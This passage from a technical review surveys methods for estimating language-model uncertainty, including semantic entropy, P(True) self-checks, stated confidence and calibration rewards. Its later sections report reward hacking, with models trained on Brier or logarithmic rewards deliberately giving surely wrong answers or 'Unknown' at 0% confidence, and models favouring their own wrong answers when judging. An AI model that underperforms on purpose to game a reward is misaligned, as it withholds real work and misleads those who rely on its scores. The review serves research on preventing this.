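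Later papers report somewhat lower values for other models. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.70 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B and a 21-billion-parameter ERNIE model. These results suggest that the method's AUROC isn't fixed at 0.79, but they don't show a decline, because the datasets and grading differ.

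### Checking a biography claim by claim

Grouping whole paragraphs by meaning doesn't work, because a paragraph makes many claims and two paragraphs can agree on some and disagree on others. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't work either, because the model may write about a person's family in one sample and their profession in the next, which would show uncertainty about the order of the facts rather than the facts themselves.

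Farquhar and colleagues instead turned factual claims into questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, split the text into 150 factual claims, and labelled each by hand, finding 45 false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers computed the count-based entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions. If more than half the answers to a question were refusals, such as "unknown", they set its entropy to the maximum.

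They also loosened the grouping rule for this task because DeBERTa, which worked best here, tended to miss some equivalent pairs. They counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either a version of P(True) or directly asking whether the claim was likely to be true. It also gave the best accuracy until the system had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims, after which P(True) was slightly more accurate. Badly targeted questions were the main source of errors. The method also takes a lot of compute, because checking one claim requires 18 new answers. The test was small, covering 150 claims from 21 biographies.

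*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) describes a related method that samples further passages from the same prompt and scores each sentence of the original passage by how well the new ones support it. It doesn't group answers or compute an entropy. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists several ways to score support: text similarity (BERTScore), question answering, word sequences (n-grams), an entailment model, and prompting a language model. Prompting worked best but required a lot of computation. The test set was 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people.

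Li and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on short answers from three datasets. On one of their models, the text-similarity version had AUROCs of 0.625 to 0.675 and the prompting version had AUROCs of 0.548 to 0.685, below semantic entropy on the same datasets. The comparison is a bit unfair to SelfCheckGPT, which was designed for passages.

### Why the share of samples can be a calibrated probability

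A question with an entropy of 0.90 nats ranks as more doubtful than one with 0.33 nats, but entropy isn't a probability of error. Kuhn and colleagues therefore avoided calibration measures, since a calibrated confidence would require the total probability of every wording of an answer. Repeated sampling can estimate that total, and Nakkiran and colleagues used it to show that base models are well calibrated when they answer directly. If the model that answered the planet question is also well calibrated, answers it gives in six out of ten samples should be right about 60% of the time.

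Suppose that whenever the largest group has 70% of the probability, its answer is right only 60% of the time. The theory's loss-reducing adjustment would multiply the probability of every string in that group by 0.643, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. This would lower the group's probability to 60% and reduce the average loss on those questions by 0.023 nats per answer.

A language model has to make this adjustment one token at a time. Let g be the probability that the answer will fall in the largest group, given the text so far and a candidate next token. The correction multiplies the candidate's probability by 1 − g + 0.643g, before rescaling. This factor is 0.643 for a token that commits the model to the group's answer (g = 1) and 1 for a token that rules that answer out (g = 0). A neutral opening such as "The" leaves g at 0.7, which gives a factor of 0.75.

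A model that can compute g from the first token onwards therefore needs only a small extra circuit to make the correction, as Nakkiran and colleagues prove.

This theory predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, would be consistent with the theory. Calibration is also an average over many questions, so a calibrated model can still give the same wrong answer every time to a few of them.

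### Where the assumptions fail

The entailment model, DeBERTa, makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its judgements by hand and found that it was right on 92.7% of those from TriviaQA and 95.5% of those from CoQA. Splitting answers that mean the same thing overstates the uncertainty, so if DeBERTa misplaces one of ten equivalent answers, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33. Merging answers that differ in meaning is worse for safety because it hides disagreement. Treating G12C and G12D as equivalent, for example, would bring the entropy of the sotorasib question to 0.

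Semantic entropy can wrongly flag a confabulation even when the entailment judgements are correct, because they don't account for how much detail is needed, which depends on why somebody asked. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the algorithm counted them as different meanings and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

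Grouping also assumes that equivalence is transitive. Suppose an entailment model matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If the algorithm starts with A, it puts C in a separate group, and the entropy of the three answers is 0.64. If it starts with B, it puts all three in one group, and the entropy is 0. Li and Du criticise this dependence on order in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026).

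Semantic entropy can also be high when a model makes no errors, because some questions have several right answers. A model that is asked to name a prime number between 10 and 20 and answers 11, 13, 17 and 19 equally often has a semantic entropy of 1.39, higher than in the planet example. The datasets in these studies mostly ask for one particular fact, so their AUROCs provide little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

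Sampling takes most of the computation. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one. There are then up to 45 pairs to compare, each in both directions, but a small entailment model can do this with little computation. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough, and later methods approximate semantic entropy with fewer samples or none. However, ten samples can easily miss an alternative answer. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, all ten samples will agree in about 35% of attempts.

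A low sampling temperature makes the answers more accurate but less varied. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found their method not particularly sensitive to the sampling scheme.

Post-training can reduce variety much as a lower temperature does. Suppose it sharpened the planet answers by a factor of 2.5, the temperature that largely corrected Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF model. The probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01, and the entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0.47. Ten samples would all name Saturn in 18% of attempts, compared with 0.6% before. Sharpening the answers to every question equally needn't change how the questions rank by entropy if the probabilities are known exactly, but with ten samples, more questions would tie at zero entropy. The *Nature* results show that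 the method can still work on post-trained models.

### Unanimous mistakes

Semantic entropy is zero when a model repeats one wrong answer in every sample. Li and colleagues drew ten answers to each SQuAD question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and found that all ten were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations. The share with zero semantic entropy could be higher, because it also includes hallucinations that repeat the same mistake in different words.

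Ma and colleagues looked at the questions on which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning, where a well-calibrated model should nearly always be right. Their precision-recall scores imply error rates of about 44% for Qwen3-8B on a Chinese question-answering set, 25% for the same model on TriviaQA, and 23% and 14% for the ERNIE model. Agreement between samples is therefore a poor guarantee of correctness for these models, especially on hard questions.

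*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on claims in long answers that a web check had found unsupported. It compared the first claim in each run of consecutive unsupported claims with the rest of the run. In four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which outnumbered the first claims by nearly four to one.

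This makes sense if later samples depend on text that contains an earlier mistake. For example, once a biography has put somebody at the wrong university, the samples may agree on which department the person joined there. A fall of about a third leaves some signal, so Chakrabarti overstates the result by describing semantic entropy as going "blind" on these claims. A detector's performance depends on whether entropy also falls for true claims in the same part of the answer. This single-author preprint doesn't test whether a model repeats the mistake when asked again from the beginning.

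### Different scores from the same samples

Several groups keep the repeated samples but change what they compute from them. One approach replaces the yes-or-no judgement of equivalence with degrees of similarity. In *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024), Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues build a matrix of similarities between the answers or groups, scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1, and take the entropy of its eigenvalues:

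−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

If two answers are equally common and have a similarity of r, the matrix has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.5r elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are (1 + r)/2 and (1 − r)/2. When r = 0, their entropy is 0.69, which is the ordinary semantic entropy for two equal groups. It falls to 0.33 when r = 0.8 and to 0 when r = 1. Nikitin and colleagues prove that their measure includes semantic entropy as a special case, and report state-of-the-art results across 60 combinations of model and task.

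The motivating example for the kernel is a model whose samples are split among related answers, such as "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace", which are both good answers to the question. The kernel assigns this split less uncertainty than one among unrelated answers. This helps with questions that have several right answers, but only if the right answers are similar to each other and the wrong ones aren't. G12C and G12D are closely related terms, but they are conflicting answers to a question about sotorasib. A kernel based on topic alone would assign low uncertainty to a split between them and miss the confabulation.

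Nikitin and colleagues reduce this risk by basing similarity on an entailment model's predictions. Li and Du combine entailment scores with a measure of closeness in meaning, so two answers count as similar only if they score high on both. They also let an answer belong partly to several groups, which removes the dependence on order, and use Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable weight for rare meanings. They report more stable estimates when there are few samples or the similarity judgements are noisy.

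When all the samples give the same answer, no measure of variety can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. Ma and colleagues try to do this with the logits of the answers' tokens. To compute their score, semantic energy, for a group of answers, they average the logits within each answer, add up these averages, divide by the total number of samples and reverse the sign, so lower energy means more confidence. Unlike semantic entropy, semantic energy gives each group of answers to a question its own score. If the logits were similar and positive, the group of seven G12C answers would have lower energy than the group of three G12D answers.

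Converting logits to probabilities discards their overall level. Two candidate tokens with logits of 20 and 18 have the same probabilities as two with logits of 10 and 8, because only the difference affects the result. Ma and colleagues argue that higher logits indicate that a model has had more training on similar material. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the training loss, so it isn't obvious that this should work, and the evidence has to come from experiments.

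On questions where all samples agreed, semantic entropy necessarily had an AUROC of 0.50, while semantic energy scored between 0.59 and 0.67. On all questions, semantic energy improved AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 over semantic entropy. The logits therefore carry a weak signal about unanimous mistakes. But semantic entropy was the only baseline, so these results don't show whether the logits do better than ordinary token probabilities. Average token probability did about as well on Tan and colleagues' consistent errors, in a different model.

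*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome. Ma and colleagues agree, and hope that energy will measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues don't separate the two. The distinction is hard to apply here, since a model may give random birthdays because it lacks the knowledge to choose one.

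Li and colleagues keep the score the same but fine-tune the model on several wordings of each correct answer. They can then add preference training that rewards varied wordings over repetitive ones. Semantic entropy does not depend on wording, so this training helps only if it makes wrong answers vary in meaning more than right ones, which they report it does.

Both kinds of training together raised the average AUROC across three models and three datasets from 0.71 to 0.76. Ordinary fine-tuning, without the varied wordings, raised it to 0.74, so only about half of the gain came from the added variety. Fine-tuning also changes which questions a model gets wrong, so these AUROCs are measured on different sets of mistakes.

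## Asking a model whether its own answer is true

Unlike semantic entropy, P(True) scores each answer separately, so it could rank the seven G12C answers about sotorasib above the three G12D ones.

### The two prompts

Kadavath and colleagues use four steps:

1. Give the model a question and sample an answer at temperature 1.
2. Write a new prompt that repeats the question and presents the sampled text as a "Proposed Answer".
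3. Ask whether the proposed answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and end the prompt at the point where the model has to choose.
4. Read the probabilities of the two options.

Suppose A has a probability of 0.60, B has 0.20, and other tokens share the rest. Rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives a P(True) of 0.75. This is the same as applying the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), to the logit margin m between A and B, which here is log(0.60/0.20) = 1.10.

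The prompt doesn't identify the proposed answer as the model's own, so the method works on answers from any source. Kadavath and colleagues first tried it on human-written answers, pairing the right option for each BIG Bench question with a randomly chosen wrong one. Their 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. They expected the model to find its own samples harder to judge.

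The second form of the prompt shows the model five of its own samples before asking it to judge one of them. In the paper's example, the question asks for the third US president, the samples are Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington, and the answer to judge is Monroe. The list roughly shows the model's distribution of answers. Here the spread of names indicates uncertainty, and the list includes a better answer, Jefferson. Semantic entropy also uses how often answers recur, but it applies a fixed formula, whereas this prompt lets the model combine that information with whatever else it has learned about the answers. However, if all five samples say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the list only adds support for the mistake.

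### Results on five tasks

Kadavath and colleagues tested both prompts on TriviaQA, arithmetic, HumanEval, Lambada (filling in a missing word in a passage) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems with written reasoning).

P(True) separated the 52-billion-parameter model's right and wrong answers in the setting labelled zero-shot, though that prompt contained six hand-written examples. Calibration was poor, with almost all the arithmetic answers, for instance, scoring above 0.5. Adding 20 graded examples to the prompt largely corrected the calibration but improved AUROC much less. These examples came from the same test sets as the questions, so a user would need some graded answers to similar questions to get the same improvement.

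Showing the model five samples helped considerably on the short-answer tasks but less on GSM8K and HumanEval, possibly because two correct programs or worked solutions can look quite different, which makes agreement harder to see. Combining 20 examples with five samples gave the best Brier score on every task. But Brier scores can mislead on hard tasks, since a small model that solves 2% of problems can score 0.02 just by giving every answer a P(True) of zero.

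Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size.

Models of each size also judged samples from models of other sizes. Larger models were better judges, even of their own samples. Samples from smaller models were always easier to judge, so the largest model's samples were the hardest for every judge, including the largest model itself.

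### Tests on newer models

Later results vary a lot. P(True) averaged an AUROC of 0.70 in the *Nature* study of semantic entropy, and *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* reports 0.65 to 0.72 for four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found P(True) close to useless, at 0.51 to 0.61 for three models. One of these, a Gemini model, scored 0.507 with P(True) and 0.812 when it stated its confidence directly.

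The second pass should also predict errors better than the token probabilities the model already produces with its answer. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared the two on multiple-choice questions with five small models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, P(True) raised the AUROC of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.555 to 0.886. The gain looks large partly because the baseline, length-normalised probability, was barely better than chance, but 0.886 is still high. A DeepSeek model of about the same size did worse with P(True) than with the baseline, and P(True) was less reliable on TruthfulQA. Phalod concludes that the method's value depends on the task, the model and the wording of the prompt.

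*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested four open-weight models and one frontier model, and found no systematic relation between a model's size and how well its self-evaluation ranked its answers. This conflicts less with the 2022 results than it seems to, because larger models are better judges but make mistakes that are harder to spot, and the two effects can cancel. The experiments also suggest that choosing the best answer is different from judging whether it is right. Having a model compare its samples produced some of the most accurate answers but usually the worst confidence scores, while having it judge each answer separately produced better confidence scores.

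### Whether checking is easier than answering

Solving an equation can take many steps, while checking a proposed solution takes one substitution. If checking is generally easier than solving, a model should be able to recognise mistakes that it couldn't avoid making. Kadavath and colleagues found a growing difference between accuracy on answers above the 0.5 threshold and overall accuracy. They took this as support for the idea, interpreting it to mean that self-evaluation was improving faster than answering.

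This inference is weak because the difference between accuracy on accepted answers and overall accuracy can grow without any improvement in checking. Suppose a model accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If 5% of its answers are right, about 9.5% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 4.5 points. If half its answers are right, the same acceptance rates give 67%, a gain of 17 points. The cross-model AUROCs are better evidence that larger models check better, but they don't compare checking with answering either.

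Comparing how well a model judges answers with how well it produces them requires a correction for guessing, because random guesses get about half of true-or-false verdicts right but very few questions such as a person's birthday. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, subtract the score a model would get by always giving the more common verdict. They also separate computational problems, where checking an answer can take far fewer steps than finding it, from factual ones, where the difference is between recognising an answer and recalling it.

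Eight open models fine-tuned on sentences stating invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, could verify a fact before they could produce it. Later training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to verify the facts less than their ability to produce them. GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap on scores of NBA games from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If those verdicts are independent, then given one true and one false score for a game, the model would accept the true one and reject the false one 70% of the time. But the researchers made up the false scores, and a model's own wrong answers may be harder to reject.

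When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. So two incompatible answers can both have a P(True) near 1, which couldn't happen if the scores formed a single probability distribution over the possible answers.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models check answers that models had produced, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. The checker wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The paper's measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers, the same difference that Kadavath and colleagues examined. Models gained least from checking their own answers, and more accurate models gained no more than weaker ones. Mathematics and logic puzzles were the easiest to verify. Checking a factual answer required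 much the same knowledge as giving it.

Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already checked their work while answering, since phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Asking a reasoning model to judge its finished answer may therefore add less than it did for the base models of 2022.

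*Hard2Verify* (2025) found that when three models judged their own steps on hard mathematics, the share of accurate verdicts was higher than the share of correct steps. Approving every step would only have made the two shares equal, so the models' verdicts carried some information.

Researchers define the gap between verification and generation differently. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) counts any rule that picks one answer out of several as a verifier, including a majority vote, so a model can show a gap under that definition without judging any answer. The evidence supports the claims that checking is easier where a problem has a test that takes less work than solving it again, and that a model can often recognise a fact it fails to recall, but not the general claim that checking is easier than generating.

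### Why a model accepts its own mistakes

The most basic problem is that a model has the same learned errors when it judges an answer as when it gives one. If it has incorrectly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will probably repeat the mistake when asked whether that is true.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this in six vision-language models, which take images as well as text, using questions about medical images. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average. The rate was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general questions, so the high figure is partly due to the medical subject. All six models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even though the prompts didn't identify the author. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for their own. At those odds, a model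 that accepts 60% of other models' mistakes would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

Favouritism isn't the only possible explanation for this. When the models answered again without seeing their first answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. A model's own mistakes are also all on questions it got wrong, while some of the other models' mistakes are on questions it can answer.

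Solving the problem again is therefore a poor check. Jin and colleagues did better by having the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This reduced false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with the best method that only hid the original answer.

Studies of self-preference test whether a model favours text because it wrote it. In most of them, a model acts as judge, comparing two responses, one of them its own, and picking the better. Choosing its own is legitimate when that response is better, so recent work concentrates on cases where it is worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that these are questions the judge answered badly, on which its choices may be little better than guesses. They replaced the judge's bad response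 with another model's bad response to the same question, and counted as self-preference only the extra probability that the judge gave to its own.

About half the results from four earlier experiments lost statistical significance. On reading-comprehension questions, for example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave its own worse responses a 33.5% chance of winning, but gave other models' bad responses a higher chance. Some bias remained on open-ended instructions, where the extra probability a Gemma 2 model gave its own responses was 22.9 points, and among Qwen2.5 models the figure rose from about zero at half a billion parameters to 11.9 points at 32 billion. This evidence does not justify dismissing self-preference, especially for larger models.

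The author named on a text can also affect the score a model gives it. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that the score for Claude's text fell from 60% to 18% when the label attributed it to Gemini. The P(True) prompt avoids this effect because it doesn't name an author.

A model asked whether its own answer is true can still favour one of the options regardless of the answer. "True" is always option A in Kadavath and colleagues' prompt, so a model that favours the letter A or the word "True" will give every answer a higher score. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) found both biases by swapping the order of the options for a set of statements about images, with about half of the statements true. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "true" 74% of the time in one order and 98.5% in the other.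 LLaVA-NeXT-7B chose A 79% and 85% of the time, whichever option it stood for.

We can write the margin of "True" over "False" as s + t + a, where s is the support for the answer, t is the model's preference for the word "True" and a is its preference for the letter that initially labels "True". Swapping the letters changes the margin to s + t − a, so averaging the two margins removes the letter preference but leaves the word preference, giving s + t. If t is the same for every answer, moving the threshold corrects for it.

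### A second model as judge

A different model may not have learned the same mistakes as the one that wrote the answer. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the checker came from a different model family. The more closely the two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Training for reasoning made Qwen models worse at filtering their own answers but better at filtering answers from other model families.

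*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found no clear benefit from having a second model review the first model's work. The test used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and documentation, logged as the work of Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 was not significantly better at finding the errors than the original model in a fresh session. The two models found partly different errors, and one review by each caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may reflect GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence. Planted errors are also a poor test of independence, because they aren't mistakes the original model was inclined to make. The paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its records for the original model can't be verified.

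Different models also share some mistakes. Song cites a study of more than 350 models which found that, when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The study also found that errors were more highly correlated among larger, more accurate models. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each more than 90% accurate on stock-market data, failed on the same items over twice as often as expected by chance. A second model is therefore likely to catch some errors that self-evaluation misses, but agreement between two strong models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges.

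## Confidence stated in words or numbers

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. A user can ask for an answer and the probability that it is correct, and the model might write "KRAS G12C, 90%". This works through any interface that returns text. The stated probability also applies to the answer however it is worded, rather than to one particular string.

But the model generates the "90" as it generated the answer, by computing a probability for every possible next token. Suppose it gives "90" a probability of 0.6, "80" 0.3 and "50" 0.1. Greedy decoding always produces 90%, sampling sometimes produces 50%, and the probability-weighted average is 83%. None of these has to match the probability of 0.70 that the model gave the token "C" when it named the mutation.

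Pretraining doesn't force a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy. The cross-entropy loss trains the model to predict the numbers people tend to write after similar answers, without comparing those numbers with how often the model's own answers are right. If stated confidence is calibrated, the model must have learned this indirectly or from further training.

### First results

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They chose arithmetic because the sums that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so the model couldn't become calibrated by copying human expressions of doubt. Each of the roughly 10,000 training examples, mostly addition and subtraction, contained a question, GPT-3's own answer, and a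 confidence equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. Right and wrong answers to the same type of question therefore had the same target confidence.

They then tested the model on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, and on multiplication and division. The Brier scores were:

| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
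|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The stated number was far better than token probability on the first set. Token probability is at a disadvantage there because a model that knows many primes has to divide its probability among them. On multiplication and division, the stated number was no better than giving every answer the same confidence. GPT-3 could learn to state a useful number, and some of that ability carried over to new kinds of question, but the number wasn't generally better than its token probabilities.

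By 2023, chat models would state a confidence without any special training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five models trained with human feedback on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA. Their baseline was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. They compared this with asking for one guess and its probability, and with asking for four guesses and a probability for each. The ECE values for two of the models were:

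| Model and method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, share of samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| GPT-3.5, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3.5, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, share of samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking for several guesses made the most difference on the two harder sets. The idea came from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after they consider alternatives. Having the model reason step by step before stating its confidence didn't help.

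Words worked about as well as numbers, but they have to be converted to probabilities. Tian and colleagues let the models choose from phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and converted these using a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5's ECE on TruthfulQA was then 0.306. It fell to 0.125 when they instead assigned each phrase the accuracy of the answers given with it in a separate graded set, so much of the error came from the survey-based conversion.

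These gains were mostly in calibration. On SciQ, asking GPT-4 for four guesses cut ECE by about three-quarters, but the area under its curve of accuracy against share of questions answered barely changed, from 0.820 to 0.815. Claude 1's area on TriviaQA fell from 0.915 to 0.814. On TruthfulQA, however, GPT-4's area rose from 0.462 to 0.619. The baseline was also weak, because reinforcement learning had already made these models' probabilities less reliable.

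In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested five models, including GPT-4, on commonsense, arithmetic, symbolic reasoning, law and ethics. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, but their accuracy was much lower. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence.

A model that states its confidence in round numbers can still be well calibrated, but many of its answers will be tied. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and 90% confidence to all the others. Then 56% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer are tied, and AUROC is only 0.60.

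Xiong and colleagues tried several prompts to reduce the overconfidence. One asked the model to judge its answer in a separate chat. Another asked for its confidence in each reasoning step, and the researchers multiplied these values, so five steps at 95% would give 77%. Some prompts greatly lowered ECE, but it remained difficult to separate right answers from wrong ones by the model's stated confidence.

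Combining stated numbers with repeated sampling improved discrimination more. One of their formulas divides the summed confidence of the samples that agree with an answer by the summed confidence of all samples. If the seven G12C answers to the sotorasib question each came with 90% and the three G12D answers with 80%, G12C would score 6.3/8.7, or 0.72. They describe the gap between text-only methods and methods that use token probabilities as narrow, with AUROCs of 0.522 and 0.605, for example. The gap is narrow mainly because both AUROCs are poor, and 0.522 is nearly chance.

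### Rewarding honest numbers

Training can supply the comparison that pretraining lacks. Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states a confidence of q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is zero only when q = p. Honestly stating p therefore gives the smallest expected penalty. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90%, and 0.30 for stating 100%.

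A scoring rule is called proper if a model minimizes its expected penalty by stating its true probability of being correct. Some natural-looking rules aren't proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the model's stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a 0.7 probability of being correct, the expected penalty is 0.7 − 0.4q. This is smallest at q = 1, so the model would do best by claiming certainty.

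A model can exploit the Brier penalty when it chooses the answer as well as the confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p as its confidence, the expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0. The model can therefore receive no penalty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding one point for a correct answer. With an honest number, the expected reward becomes

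p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and then stating its true chance of being right. The size of the Brier penalty matters, though. If it counts k times, the best expected reward is (1 − k)p + kp², which rises all the way from p = 0 only if k is at most 1. The table shows the expected rewards for an honest attempt and for deliberate failure:

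| Reward | Attempt with p = 0.3 | Attempt with p = 0.7 | Surely wrong answer at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | −0.12 | 0.28 | 0 |

The logarithmic rule is also proper. It gives log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. Even with one point added for correctness, a model gains by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success is below about 65%.

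In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards are safe when the bonus for a right answer can depend on the stated confidence. They also connected these rewards to the test that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t. Suppose the examiner draws t at random with density 2(1 − t), which favours low thresholds, after the model has stated its confidence q, and counts the answer only if q exceeds t. The average score is then 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This equals correctness minus the Brier penalty, so that reward is the test score averaged over all thresholds with this weighting.

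The same researchers trained models of up to about 4 billion parameters with different rewards and found that the loophole occurred in practice. With the Brier or logarithmic rule as the only reward, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four training sets, including easy mathematics problems that it solved 95% of the time when trained for correctness. Using correctness minus the Brier score as the reward kept accuracy close to the level reached by training on correctness alone.

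The version with a double Brier penalty had more varied effects. It did no harm on one set of mathematics problems, but accuracy fell to zero on another. On a set of reading questions, some with the evidence removed, accuracy fell by 16% on the easy ones and 54% on the hard ones, relative to training on correctness alone. Some models wrote "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues count this as reward hacking, which is right if the aim is to get the model's best attempt. But the reward favours giving up when the chance of success is below 50%, and some users would want a model to abstain in those cases. The fall to zero on the second mathematics set is harder to defend, since the model could solve about half of the easy problems there.

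*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) addresses the loophole another way. It trains a diagnostic model's stated confidence with a logarithmic reward that has no bonus for correctness, and alternates this with supervised training on the correct diagnosis, which counteracts any drift towards deliberately wrong answers.

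### What training achieves

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

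| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets ECE | Other datasets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated, after correctness reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answer's token probability, after correctness reward | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate classifier, for answers after correctness reward | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
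| Stated, after correctness minus Brier | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

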